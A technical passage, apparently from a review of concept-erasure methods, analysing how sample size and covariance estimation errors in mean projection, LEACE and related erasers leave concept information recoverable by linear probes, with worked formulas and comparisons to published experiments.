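The strength of the concept cancels in this bound, as it did in the approximation for strong concepts. The dimension enters through σ as well as through the logarithm. Lee and colleagues require that an example lie at a distance of t or more from its group mean with probability at most 2 exp(−t²/2σ²). In whitened coordinates most examples lie at a distance of about √d, so σ² must be at least a constant times d. The bound is therefore proportional to d log d/(n p_min), compared with (d − 1)/(np(1 − p)) for τ. If p_min is the smaller group's actual share, 1/p_min and 1/(p(1 − p)) differ by at most a factor of two, so the rates agree except for the logarithm. The logarithm comes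 from the concentration inequality used in the proof, and Lee and colleagues point out that another inequality, which needs bounded data, avoids the factor of d that produces it.

Yet their theorem requires more examples when the concept is weak. Its term for the mean difference is proportional to σ²/(p_min g²ε²), where ε is the required accuracy of the direction and g is a lower bound on the length of the part of δ outside the other forbidden directions. This is consistent with the d/n law because the two results use different targets. A weak concept has a short δ, whose direction is hard to estimate, so reaching a fixed angle requires many examples. But the same angular error leaves less leakage when δ is short. If the target is a fixed residual length ρ, the permissible angle is about ρ/Δ. When only the mean difference is forbidden, g can be set to Δ, and the term becomes σ²/(p_min ρ²),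 so the number of examples no longer depends on Δ.

The choice of units matters more, because Lee and colleagues measure angles in the original coordinates, where a small angle does not guarantee low leakage. If most of the variance lies in a few directions, an estimate that is accurate overall can still have errors in the low-variance directions that are large compared with the spread there. The earlier example of a truncated singular value shows how much a probe can gain from one such direction. A bound on the overlap limits the AUROC only when combined with a lower bound on the variances that the attacker can use.

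The theorem is more useful for rates than for planning a dataset. For example, if c = 1 and the bound should hold with 95% probability, then for whitened normal data with d = 768 and balanced classes, the bound is about 55 times larger than τ. The theorem also gives a sufficient number of examples without showing that fewer would fail. For an eraser that projects out the raw sample difference of well-behaved data, the calculation of R provides the missing evidence, because it gives the residual's approximate size and not just an upper bound. Someone who knows more about δ, for instance that only a few coordinates carry the concept, might estimate its direction from fewer examples.

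Matching second moments as well as means is harder. The theorem's requirement then includes a term proportional to md times the variance of the matrix xxᵀ, divided by the cube of a gap between singular values. For whitened data, that variance grows with d, so this term grows like d², while the term for the means grows like d. It also increases with the inverse square of the permitted failure probability, whereas the bound on the means depends on that probability only logarithmically. Lee and colleagues also extend their algorithm to several groups by comparing each group with all the others, but the theorem covers only two.

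Estimating the forbidden directions accurately also matters for utility. An algorithm that avoids the wrong directions will keep the wrong ones, so the precision the theorem requires depends partly on how much explained variance the user is willing to lose.

### Assumptions and what breaks them

The formula for R uses means and variances, while normality matters mainly for converting R to AUROC. If scores along the residual direction have another distribution with density f and standard deviation one, a small gap √R gives an AUROC of about 0.5 + √R∫f². The integral is 0.282 for a normal distribution and 0.354 for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The excess over chance would be 25% larger for Laplace scores, and the AUROC of 0.55 at 100,000 examples would become 0.56. The residual direction usually mixes hundreds of coordinates, which tends to make scores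 along it close to normal. Very heavy tails are a more serious problem because a few extreme examples can then dominate the estimated means.

Unequal covariances matter little if the classes are balanced, because whitening with the average of the two covariances leaves τ the same. When the positive class is rare, τ depends mostly on how widely the positives vary. If their variance is twice that of the negatives in every direction, τ is about a third larger than the formula gives.

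Dependence between examples can cause much larger errors. CelebA, the collection of face photographs in He and colleagues' experiments, has 202,599 images of 10,177 people, or about 20 per person. A label such as gender is normally the same across a person's photographs. If two photographs of one person have a correlation of ρ in each coordinate, m photographs estimate a class mean only as accurately as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.3, this is about 3. A sample of 10,000 such images would then be about as accurate as 1,500 independent ones, so the number to use in the formula is closer to the number of people than the number of images. Tokens from the same document and frames from the same video are also dependent.

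Dependence can also make the estimate more accurate. Jin and colleagues used the TouchMoment data, which pair each video frame in which a hand first touches an object with a frame from half a second earlier. The two frames share a scene, a camera and a person, and whatever they share cancels when the eraser subtracts one class mean from the other. If paired frames have a correlation of ρ, the error variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.8, a paired sample estimates δ as accurately as an independent sample five times its size. Pairing does not reduce Δ, so the concept is no weaker before erasure.

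Labelling errors increase leakage even when they are random. If 10% of the labels in each class of a balanced sample are wrong, the expected sample difference still points along δ, but its length is only 0.8Δ, so the same amount of noise tilts it further. For a strong concept, the squared residual grows by 56%, a factor of 1/0.8². In the worked example with 10,000 examples, the best attacker's AUROC on correctly labelled new data would rise from 0.65 to 0.68. Errors that depend on an example's content are worse because they turn the expected direction away from δ, which a larger sample with the same pattern of errors would not correct.

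## What errors in the estimated covariance change

Mean projection requires only the two class means, but LEACE also requires the covariance matrix of the representation. For d = 768, this matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, far too many to estimate accurately from a few thousand examples. However bad the estimate is, an attacker that trains without a penalty on its weights recovers exactly as much of the concept after LEACE as after mean projection. Errors in the covariance do affect how much LEACE changes the data and how much of the concept other kinds of attacker can recover.

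### Every whitening matrix removes the same direction

Let W be any invertible matrix, and let Q be the orthogonal projection onto the line through Wδ̂, where δ̂ is the estimated difference of class means. The linear part of LEACE is then

$$P = I - W^{-1} Q\, W .$$

The *kernel* of P, the set of vectors that P sends to zero, is the line through δ̂ for every invertible W, even one that doesn't resemble the true whitening matrix. The vector Wδ̂ lies on the line that Q projects onto, so QWδ̂ = Wδ̂ and Pδ̂ = δ̂ − W⁻¹Wδ̂ = 0. Conversely, if Pv = 0, then Wv = QWv, so Wv is a multiple of Wδ̂ and v is a multiple of δ̂.

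The formula for R in the previous section holds for LEACE with any invertible covariance estimate, because the scores a linear attacker can use depend only on the kernel.

LEACE-erased and mean-projected vectors also contain the same information. LEACE subtracts a multiple of δ̂ from each vector, and mean projection removes any multiple of δ̂, so applying mean projection to a LEACE-erased vector gives the same result as applying it to the original. In the four-point example, it turns the LEACE output (1, 1) into (1, 0). Similarly, applying LEACE to a mean-projected vector recovers the LEACE output. Even a nonlinear attacker can therefore learn as much from one version as from the other, if it is flexible enough to apply a linear map to its input.

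Other erasers share this kernel. SPLICE, a projection designed to preserve the representation's covariance with a chosen task, sends the cross-covariance to zero, as LEACE does. If two projections have the same kernel, a new linear classifier trained for the task without a penalty will make the same predictions after either one. What LEACE and SPLICE are each designed to preserve therefore matters only if the classifier is penalized, stops training early or has weights fixed in advance.

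For a concept with several coordinates, the kernel is the column space of the estimated cross-covariance matrix. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an extreme example in which the representation and the concept each have four coordinates and their cross-covariance is invertible. LEACE must then map every input to zero, even though some of the covariances are small. Sampling noise can have a similar effect by raising the estimated matrix's rank above that of the true one. If a label has 50 classes whose true means differ in only three directions, LEACE fitted to a sample will normally remove 49 directions.

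### What the estimate does change

With an invertible covariance estimate Σ̃, the earlier LEACE formula for a binary concept becomes

$$r(x) = x - \left[a^\top(x-\mu)\right]\hat\delta, \qquad a = \frac{\tilde\Sigma^{-1}\hat\delta}{\hat\delta^\top\tilde\Sigma^{-1}\hat\delta} .$$

The estimated covariance affects the erasure only through the vector a, which determines how far each point moves along δ̂. Setting Σ̃ to the identity matrix gives mean projection, apart from a constant shift.

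The mean squared change is the squared length of δ̂ times the variance of aᵀx. LEACE chooses a to minimize this variance subject to aᵀδ̂ = 1, but it computes the variance from Σ̃, so errors in Σ̃ make the edit larger than necessary on new data.

The raw size of the residual mean difference also depends on a. With ξ for the error in δ̂, as before, the residual is

$$P\delta = -\xi + (a^\top\xi)\,\hat\delta .$$

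Mean projection subtracts the multiple of δ̂ that minimizes the length of the leftover gap, so no eraser with the same kernel leaves a shorter one. In the five-point example, the gap has length 0.28 after mean projection and 0.47 after LEACE. But the points are also more spread out along the gap after LEACE, so the longer gap doesn't mean that LEACE leaks more.

But a longer gap does help an attacker that penalizes large weights. In that example, the leaking score x₂ − 7x₁ requires weights (−7, 1) after mean projection, which have squared length 50. After LEACE, the weights (−3, −3) rank the points identically and have squared length 18. In general, the shortest weights that produce a given score after LEACE are no longer than any that produce it after mean projection. With the same penalty, the attacker's training objective is therefore at least as low after LEACE. Comparing two erasers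 with a penalized probe may partly measure this effect, and standardizing the erased features first would change the result again.

A later layer of a neural network, by contrast, has weights that are already fixed, so it can't compensate for a change in a and receives whatever noise the edit adds. *LEACE* shows how much this can matter by comparing its method with spectral attribute removal (SAL) when erasing parts of speech from every layer of language models. SAL orthogonally projects out the cross-covariance, which for a binary concept is the same as mean projection. Both methods set the estimated cross-covariance at each layer to zero, but SAL did more damage to the models' predictions of text.

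### Sample eigenvalues spread out

The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are the variances along its principal directions. Suppose that the true variance is one in every direction. The sample eigenvalues still differ from one another, and when d and n are large, the Marchenko–Pastur law says that the nonzero ones fill the interval

$$\left[\left(1-\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2,\ \left(1+\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2\right].$$

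For d = 768 and n = 1,000, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance range from 0.015 to 3.5. Some directions therefore seem to have 230 times the variance of others, even though the population variance is 1 in every direction.

LEACE inverts the covariance, so errors in the estimated covariance matter most where the sample variance is too small. An eigenvalue of 0.015 becomes 65 after inversion, when it should be 1. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) describes the same problem for probes, where whitening massively inflates the scale of some uninformative coordinates when there are many features relative to examples.

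The vector Σ̃⁻¹δ̂ is also the direction of Fisher's linear discriminant, a method for separating two classes. It overfits because LEACE in effect uses a regression on the other d − 1 coordinates to estimate how much of each point's position along δ̂ to preserve. If all coordinates are independent within each class, the others don't help predict that position, and mean projection is the best edit. But a regression with 767 predictors and 1,000 examples will find accidental correlations, which make the edit look smaller than it should on the fitting sample and add noise on new data.

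Standard regression results give the average size of this effect for normal data with equal variances. The table shows the part of the mean squared change that comes from within-class variation, as a multiple of the smallest possible value on the population. For mean projection, this multiple is about 1 throughout.

| Fitting sample n (d = 768) | Nonzero sample eigenvalues | LEACE change, fitting sample | LEACE change, new data |
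|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1 to 14 | 0 | 1.15 |
| 500 | 0.06 to 5.0 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 750 | 0.0001 to 4.0 | 0 | 43 |
| 800 | 0.0004 to 3.9 | 0.04 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 to 3.5 | 0.23 | 4.3 |
| 2,000 | 0.14 to 2.6 | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.52 to 1.6 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| 100,000 | 0.83 to 1.2 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

At n = 1,000, fitted LEACE raises the within-class variance along δ̂ from 1 to 3.3, although it is supposed to remove variation in that direction. Mean projection would reduce the variance to 0. All of the variance along δ̂ after fitted LEACE comes from a random mixture of other coordinates. It is small compared with the total variance of 768, so it may not matter to a classifier that uses all directions equally, but it could have a much larger effect on a network layer that depends heavily on δ̂.

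Errors in the estimated covariance barely change the raw gap between class means in this setting. At n = 1,000 they add less than 1% to the gap's squared length, because the accidental correlations don't tend to line up with ξ. The difference between LEACE and mean projection was larger in the five-point example because the coordinates there were truly correlated.

Real correlations are the reason to use LEACE. If the population covariance is known, mean projection can make a change up to (κ + 1)²/4κ times as large as LEACE's, where κ is the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest. This upper limit is about 23,000 for the more evenly spread of the two feature sets that Jin and colleagues studied, but the actual factor depends on the direction of δ and may be close to one. LEACE can therefore be the better choice even when estimation error makes its edit four times larger than necessary.

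### Fewer examples than dimensions

When n is below d, the sample covariance matrix is singular, and LEACE uses the pseudoinverse. The kernel of the erasure map is still the line through δ̂, so the class means of the fitting sample match exactly after erasure.

The zeros in the table have a simple explanation. With at most d + 1 examples in general position, a linear function can fit the labels perfectly, and aᵀ(x − μ) does so: it equals 1 − p for every fitted positive and −p for every fitted negative. LEACE therefore moves all positives by the same vector and all negatives by another, with no change to the differences within a class. This coincides with oracle LEACE, a variant that has access to the label of each point it edits. EleutherAI's *oracle leace* derives its formula, which for a binary concept is

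$$r(x, z) = x - (z-p)\,\delta .$$

LEACE has in effect memorized the labels of the fitting sample. For a new point, aᵀ(x − μ) is only the output of an overfitted classifier. At n = 750, the edit looks almost ideal if distortion is measured on the fitting sample, but the distortion on new data is near its worst.

The table's last column rises as n approaches d and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. With 100 examples, the pseudoinverse can exploit few accidental correlations, and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is well above zero. With 750, it can exploit many, and some nonzero eigenvalues are tiny. Small samples are still a poor choice, because leakage falls steadily with n, as the previous section showed, and at n = 100 the eraser hardly affects the concept.

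### Shrinkage and eigenvalue floors

Statisticians usually deal with spread-out eigenvalues by *shrinkage*, which mixes the sample covariance S with a simpler target matrix. The Python library scikit-learn implements the method of Ledoit and Wolf as

$$\tilde\Sigma = (1-s)\,S + s\,\bar\lambda\, I,$$

where λ̄ is the average eigenvalue and s is a weight between 0 and 1. Ledoit and Wolf calculate s from the data so as to minimize the expected squared error of the matrix entries. Oracle approximating shrinkage (OAS) uses the same mixture with a different formula for s. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) describes it as a way to improve conditioning, meaning the ratio between the extreme eigenvalues, when the sample is small for the number of features.

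For any s above zero, Σ̃ is invertible, so the kernel argument applies and the class means of the fitting sample still match exactly. As s increases from 0 to 1, the LEACE edit gradually becomes mean projection. Shrinkage makes the edit larger on the fitting sample, where the unshrunk version is optimal by construction, but usually smaller on new data. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* accordingly reserves the name "exact LEACE" for the unregularized version.

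Ledoit and Wolf's target has equal variance in every direction. *Symmetry-Aware Convex Shrinkage for High-Dimensional Covariance Estimation* (2026) argues that a target reflecting known structure in the data is better when there are few examples. Any positive-definite target preserves the guarantee on the fitting sample, so the choice matters only for distortion.

Nonlinear shrinkage keeps the sample's eigenvectors and adjusts each eigenvalue separately. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* uses Ledoit and Wolf's 2020 version. According to *A Non-Asymptotic Class of Dense Precision Matrix Estimators* (2025), their 2017 version raises the small eigenvalues and lowers the large ones, and it targets out-of-sample variance. This is close to the right target for LEACE, because finding the a with the least variance subject to aᵀδ̂ = 1 is the same problem as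 finding the least risky portfolio with a given expected return, and in both cases the variance that matters is on new data. Linear shrinkage that minimizes the squared error of matrix entries is less suitable, because this error mostly reflects the large eigenvalues, while LEACE is most sensitive to the small ones.

These formulas generally assume independent examples. *Cleaning large-dimensional covariance matrices for correlated samples* (2021) simulates observations that are correlated over time, with half of the true eigenvalues at 1 and half at 3. A standard nonlinear formula had an error of 53% on the paper's measure, compared with 12% for a formula that accounted for the correlation. An eraser fitted to consecutive video frames or to tokens from the same documents has the same problem, and a formula that counts every token as an independent example will shrink too little.

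An eigenvalue floor, such as the one Jin and colleagues used, limits how much the inverse can magnify a direction, and it also preserves the guarantee. Forgetting to center the data when estimating the covariance, a mistake that scikit-learn's *Covariance estimation* warns about, preserves the guarantee too, because it changes *a* but not the kernel.

With an unshrunk, invertible sample covariance, LEACE performs the same edit whatever units the features are in. Jin and colleagues point out that shrinkage toward the identity and floors generally break this kind of consistency, because a direction with low variance in one set of units may have high variance in another. Two teams with the same data and shrinkage formula can therefore get different edits if only one of them standardizes the features first. An unpenalized attacker would still do equally well against both edits.

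### Truncation

Discarding small eigenvalues is riskier than raising them because the class difference in the discarded directions stays in the data, even in the fitting sample.

Code can also truncate the small singular values of the whitened cross-covariance WΣ_XZ. For a concept with many classes, this avoids removing directions that contain only noise. The guarantee then no longer holds exactly, because every direction that truncation leaves in the data has some covariance with the label in the fitting sample.

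With a binary label there is only one singular value. It equals √(p(1 − p)) times the multiple correlation between the representation and the label, where p is the fraction of examples with the concept. The correlation is at most 1, so a fixed cutoff can stop the eraser from removing a rare concept. With a cutoff of 0.01, the eraser would leave the data unchanged for any concept present in fewer than about one in 10,000 examples, even if a probe could identify every one of them. A cutoff relative to the largest singular value avoids this.

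| Treatment of the estimates | Class means of the fitting sample match exactly? |
|---|---|
| Linear shrinkage of the covariance (Ledoit–Wolf, OAS) | Yes |
| Nonlinear shrinkage or an eigenvalue floor | Yes |
| Pseudoinverse that drops only zero eigenvalues | Yes |
| Dropping small but real eigenvalues | No, unless δ̂ has no component there |
| Dropping nonzero singular values of the cross-covariance | No |

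### What the concept-erasure library does

EleutherAI's LEACE library has used shrinkage since June 2023 to make its covariance estimates robust to small samples, according to the GitHub thread *Use shrinkage for (cross-)covariance estimation* (norabelrose, 2023). The usage example in *Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of the library's documentation, sets no covariance options, so anyone who follows it relies on the defaults of the installed version.

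The library can process data in batches, keeping only running covariance and cross-covariance statistics. The original Ledoit–Wolf weight can't be computed from these statistics because it requires the individual examples. The thread contains two functions that need only the sample covariance and n. The first was meant to implement a variant of Ledoit–Wolf for normal data, but as posted, it squares each entry of the matrix instead of multiplying the matrix by itself. For standardized features, this makes the denominator of the weight zero.

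Later in the thread, norabelrose reported switching the library to a different formula, which does not assume normal data and minimizes the squared error of the matrix entries as d and n tend to infinity. Its target is again the average eigenvalue times the identity. With this target, the posted code simplifies to

$$s = \frac{d}{n}\cdot\frac{\bar\lambda^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\lambda)},$$

where Var(λ̂) is the variance of the sample eigenvalues. If all true variances are equal, the Marchenko–Pastur law makes Var(λ̂) about (d/n)λ̄², so s is close to 1 and the library's LEACE is almost the same as mean projection. This is the right answer in that case, and it removes nearly all of the excess change in the table above.

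Representations with a few dominant directions get much less shrinkage. If the variance in 768-dimensional data is as concentrated as it would be if 20 directions shared it equally, s is about 0.02 at n = 1,000. The target then adds 2% of the average variance to every direction. The estimate for a direction with a thousandth of the average variance is therefore about 20 times too high, so light shrinkage works much like a floor on the estimated variances.

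The thread's title also mentions shrinking the cross-covariance, but both functions apply only to a square covariance matrix. Shrinking the cross-covariance can affect the guarantee, depending on how it is done. Multiplying the whole estimate by a nonzero constant would leave the kernel unchanged, but shrinking some coordinates more than others would tilt the kernel away from δ̂.

### Erasers whose kernel depends on the covariance

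Some other covariance-based erasers do leak more when the covariance is wrong. Jin and colleagues studied one that starts from the weights w of a trained logistic probe. For centered features, a single step of their procedure is equivalent to

$$x' = x - \frac{w^\top x}{w^\top\tilde\Sigma w}\,\tilde\Sigma w .$$

LEACE removes the direction δ̂, and the covariance affects only how far each point moves. Here the probe w determines which score the edit sets to zero. The edit removes the direction Σ̃w, which changes with the covariance estimate. If w is proportional to Σ̃⁻¹δ̂, then Σ̃w points along δ̂ and the step is the same as in LEACE. Otherwise, part of the class difference remains even in the fitting sample.

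The team estimated the covariance from different numbers of examples using OAS shrinkage, and drew five random subsamples at each size below the full training set. The V-JEPA2 features had 1,024 dimensions. On 100DOH, a set of images labelled for whether a hand is touching something, the median AUROC after one step was 0.838 with 200 examples (range 0.830 to 0.845). With all 17,206 training examples, it was 0.639. On TouchMoment, the median was 0.844 with 500 examples, and the AUROC was 0.722 with all 11,564.

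The range on 100DOH is narrow, so an unlucky subsample is an unlikely explanation. OAS gives more weight to the identity when there are few examples, and if the identity replaces Σ̃, the step only projects out w. In a separate analysis of a smaller 100DOH set, with 1,600 training images, that projection left an AUROC of 0.827 after one step, compared with 0.586 with an OAS covariance. The result with 200 examples is therefore about what one would expect if the covariance estimate contributed very little, although the two analyses used different images and attackers.

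These figures do not measure leakage from LEACE. Jin and colleagues also fitted LEACE with an OAS covariance to samples of different sizes. Any improvement with sample size in those fits must come from better estimates of the class means, except for any part due to the attacker's penalty.

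## Leakage measured at different sample sizes

The leakage formulas so far describe the best possible linear attacker, which already knows which direction to use on the erased data. A real attacker has to find that direction from examples, and experiments on artificial data, video features, face photographs and sentences measure how much it recovers.

### Artificial data

Jin and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which each example has 1,024 independent standard normal coordinates and its label is the sign of the first one. Setting the first coordinate to zero removes the concept completely, because the other 1,023 are independent of it. Anything that a linear attacker recovers after mean projection must therefore come from error in the estimated direction.

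In each of ten runs, the team fitted mean projection to a balanced sample from a pool of 10,000 examples, trained a logistic attacker on 2,000 separate erased examples, and tested it once on another 2,000. The attacker's AUROC was 0.881 when the fitting sample had 100 examples, 0.754 with 1,000, 0.683 with 2,000, 0.622 with 4,000 and 0.572 with 8,000. When the eraser instead set the true concept coordinate to zero, the AUROC was 0.499 at every size.

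With 2,000 test examples and ten runs, chance would move an average AUROC by about 0.004, so chance does not explain the leakage at 8,000 examples. The leakage remains even though that sample has nearly eight examples per dimension and no concept could be easier to remove.

### An attacker with m examples

Learning the residual direction from examples introduces a second estimation error, so He and colleagues treat their AUROC formula only as an upper reference. The extended calculation below includes this error. The extension and the predictions that follow from it are new calculations rather than published results.

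Suppose the attacker has m erased examples, half of them positive, and uses the difference between their class means as its weights. A heavily penalized logistic attacker learns nearly the same weights, because the gradient at zero weights points along this difference. Let r be the residual mean difference, with squared length R. The attacker's estimate of r is r + ζ, where the error ζ has variance 4/m in each of the d − 1 remaining dimensions and a squared length of about 4(d − 1)/m.

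In high dimensions ζ is nearly perpendicular to r, so the resulting score separates the two classes on new data by about R. The standard deviation of the score within a class equals the length of the weights, which the error has increased. The AUROC is therefore

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{R}{\sqrt{2\left(R+4(d-1)/m\right)}}\right).$$

As m grows, this approaches Φ(√(R/2)), the value for the best linear attacker. For unbalanced classes, 4/m becomes 1/(mp(1 − p)).

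In the earlier worked example, with 768 dimensions, Δ = 2 and 10,000 fitting examples, the best attacker has an AUROC of 0.65. An attacker with 1,000 examples would reach only 0.54, one with 10,000 would reach 0.60, and one with 100,000 would reach 0.64.

For a strong concept and a large fitting sample, R is close to 4(d − 1)/n and the formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2(d-1)}{n}\cdot\frac{m}{n+m}}\right).$$

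The last fraction accounts for the loss from the attacker's limited data. If m stays fixed while n grows, the measured excess over 0.5 eventually falls in proportion to 1/n, while the excess for the best attacker falls only in proportion to 1/√n. A learning curve measured with m fixed therefore makes the eraser seem to improve faster than it does.

The attacker's fitting method also affects measured leakage. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, analyzed linear regression on features from a pretraining stage. In their model, the estimation error due to noise is proportional to γ/(1 − γ), where γ < 1 is the number of features per labelled example, so it grows without limit as γ approaches one. An attacker trained without a weight penalty on barely more examples than dimensions can therefore do much worse than the formula above predicts, and its failure would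 be only weak evidence that the eraser worked.

### Testing the formula

In the artificial data, the class means of the first coordinate are ±√(2/π), so Δ² is 8/π, or 2.55. The eraser's error τ is 4,092/n, and the attacker's term 4(d − 1)/m is 2.05. The third column of the table gives the resulting predictions.

| Fitting sample n | Measured | Formula | Formula with corrected variance | Ridge attacker | Unlimited attacker |
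|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.881 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.754 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 2,000 | 0.683 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 4,000 | 0.622 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 8,000 | 0.572 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The formula is accurate to about 0.01 from 2,000 examples upwards, but it is 0.09 too low at 100. Most of the discrepancy comes from the shape of the concept coordinate's distribution. The formula assumes that every coordinate is normal with variance one within each class. This is true of the 1,023 irrelevant coordinates, but the label splits the concept coordinate at zero, so each class gets half of a bell curve, with a variance of 1 − 2/π, or 0.36. The classes therefore overlap less along this coordinate than the formula assumes.

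With a small fitting sample, the eraser removes a nearly random direction, and the residual mean difference still points mostly along the first coordinate. This coordinate accounts for 94% of the residual's squared length at n = 100 and 17% at n = 8,000, where the rest comes from normal coordinates, for which the assumption is correct.

For these data the normal approximation is unnecessary, because a linear score and the first coordinate are jointly normal before one conditions on the label. If their correlation is ρ, a standard result for three correlated normal variables gives

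$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\rho/\sqrt2\right).$$

The fourth column of the table applies this to the attacker that compares class means, which closes about half of the gap at n = 100. The rest of the gap remains because the logistic attacker does better than a comparison of class means when the concept is still strong. Ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) approximates the logistic attacker more closely. The fifth column uses a ridge penalty of 0.35 times the feature variance, roughly comparable to the penalty in the experiment, and matches all five measurements to within about 0.005. Lowering the penalty to 0.2 times the feature variance changes the predictions by at most about 0.005.

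Without erasure, the same ridge calculation gives an AUROC of about 0.90. Fitting the eraser to 100 examples lowered the attacker's AUROC only slightly, to 0.881.

Rescaling the first coordinate to variance one within each class would not solve the problem, because it would raise Δ to 2.65 and the formula would then give 0.93 at n = 100, which is too high. Rescaling does not affect an unlimited attacker, but it would help a limited one by enlarging the coordinate that matters. Predictions for a limited attacker therefore depend on the units of the features it receives.

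The last column gives the AUROC of a linear attacker with unlimited data. At n = 8,000 it is 0.69, which is more than twice as far above chance as the measured 0.572. The measured value comes from an eraser fitted on 8,000 examples and an attacker trained on only 2,000, so someone with more labelled data could recover considerably more information.

### Video features

Nobody knows the true direction in real representations, but researchers can still vary the sample size. Jin and colleagues used LEACE with an OAS covariance to remove information about hand contact from their V-JEPA2 features. They split the official training data of 100DOH and TouchMoment into sets for the eraser, the attacker and the test, with no source video in more than one set, and repeated this for five different splits.

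| Dataset | AUROC, smallest fitting sample | AUROC, largest fitting sample |
|---|---|---|
| 100DOH | 0.876 (n = 100) | 0.647 (n = 6,000) |
| TouchMoment | 0.927 (n = 100) | 0.626 (n = 4,000) |

At the largest sizes, the standard deviation across the five divisions was below 0.014, so the remaining leakage is not due to an unlucky division. Before erasure, probes on the same layers had validation AUROCs of 0.885 and 0.944. These values come from different examples and a different training procedure, but they suggest that erasure with 100 fitting examples again made little difference.

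With those two values as the concept strengths, the formula predicts that the best linear attacker would reach 0.70 on 100DOH and 0.74 on TouchMoment at the largest fitting samples. The paper does not state how many examples the attacker had for these curves. If it had 2,000 to 4,000, the formula would predict 0.60 to 0.62 for 100DOH and 0.64 to 0.67 for TouchMoment, so the measurements are close to what estimation error alone would produce.

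Two features of the datasets may explain the small differences, though the experiment does not test either explanation. Some 100DOH images come from the same video, which makes the sample less informative than its size suggests and raises leakage. TouchMoment has paired frames, which make the estimated difference more accurate if both frames of a pair are in the fitting sample.

### Face photographs

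He and colleagues worked with much larger samples. They erased attributes such as eyeglasses or blond hair from 768-dimensional representations of CelebA photographs, using four image models (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE) and 85 pairs of a task attribute and an attribute to erase. The main experiment used 161,840 images of 8,142 people in five folds, and no person appeared in more than one of the sets used for fitting the eraser, training the attacker and testing. The split fractions imply about 93,000 images for fitting the eraser and 23,000 for training the attacker.

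The linear attacker's average score on new people was between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the image model, compared with exactly 0.5 for the same-sample probe. The excess is small, but the fitting sample had about 120 images per dimension.

For independent images and a strong attribute, the formula gives 0.523 if half of the images are positive, 0.538 if 10% are, and 0.552 if 5% are, which is the lowest share the team allowed when choosing attributes. The predicted average over a mixture of attributes should therefore be somewhat lower than the measured values. Dependence between photographs of the same person is a likely reason for the difference. With 20 photographs per person and a correlation of 0.3 between them, as in the earlier illustration, the prediction for a balanced attribute rises from 0.523 to 0.56. The true correlation is unknown, but a smaller one would be enough to explain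 the difference.

Even if all the images were independent, an attacker with unlimited data would reach an AUROC of 0.55 for the balanced attribute and 0.62 for the rarest. The attacker in this experiment had only a quarter as many examples as the eraser, so its AUROC exceeded chance by less than half as much in both cases.

The team also ran simulations in which incomplete erasure raised accuracy on another task. If a task is associated with the erased attribute, equalizing the class means makes a linear task score less accurate. The team derived a formula for the part of this loss that comes from pairs of examples with different attribute values, assuming that guardedness holds exactly. In 27 simulated settings with 40,000 examples and 64 dimensions, the formula's average error was 0.003. With about 31 examples per dimension instead of 625, it overestimated the loss by 0.017 to 0.029, because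 the eraser had left part of the class difference in the new data, which made the task probe more accurate. Adding the measured difference to the formula reduced the error to between 0.001 and 0.003.

### Sentence pairs

The 2023 blog post *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* reports an early observation of the effect. It used pairs of sentences that describe a more pleasant and a less pleasant situation, and took the difference between the language model Llama-2-7b-chat's hidden states for the two. The label records which sentence is more pleasant. The post split about 13,700 training pairs in half, using one half to find a concept direction and the other to train a linear probe after removing that direction, and tested the probe on about 4,800 other pairs.

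After erasure, the probe beat chance only when it trained on the half that the eraser had not used. This leakage is to be expected with so small a sample, since the hidden states have 4,096 dimensions and the eraser had fewer than two pairs per dimension.

For accuracy with balanced classes, the argument of Φ in the attacker formula becomes R/(2√(R + 4(d − 1)/m)). A logistic direction classified the original test pairs with about 83% accuracy. If we use that as the strength of the concept, the formula predicts 64% accuracy after erasure, and a much stronger concept would give 71%. These values are rough because the probe was not exactly the attacker in the formula, but they show that estimation error alone can explain accuracy well above chance.

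The post treats the probe's training accuracy as an upper bound on the information that remains and its test accuracy as a lower bound. The upper bound is not very useful here, because a hyperplane can almost always separate randomly labelled points when there are fewer than about two per dimension, and each half had about 1.7 points per dimension. An unpenalized probe could therefore reach 100% training accuracy on the second half even if the concept had been completely erased.

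Other directions were also removed for comparison. The logistic direction was the best classifier, but after it was removed, a new probe was about as accurate as with no erasure. More data would not necessarily help, because the direction that classifies best is often not the direction in which the class means differ.

### Estimation error versus several concept directions

When a new probe can still find a concept after erasure, researchers often take this to mean that several directions encode it. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on video features, removed its direction, and repeated the process with new probes until performance reached chance. This took about 20 removals for distinguishing physically possible from impossible videos, and 40 to 50 for the direction of an object's motion, or up to 80 near the output.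 They concluded that the models represent these variables in high-dimensional subspaces.

With a binary label, linear leakage left after mean projection or LEACE is not evidence that the concept occupies many directions. The difference between the two class means is a single vector, however many coordinates contribute to it. *LEACE* proves that no affine predictor beats a constant once the true vector is removed, so leakage on new data from the same distribution must come from error in the estimate. On the artificial dataset, this error left an AUROC of 0.881 even though one known direction carried the entire concept. The same reasoning applies to a label with k classes, where the true eraser removes at most k − 1 directions.

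An AUROC near 0.5 also does not show that a concept has only one direction. For example, suppose a label is 1 when two independent standard normal coordinates have the same sign. The class means are equal, so a linear attacker is at chance even before erasure, but the label depends on both coordinates.

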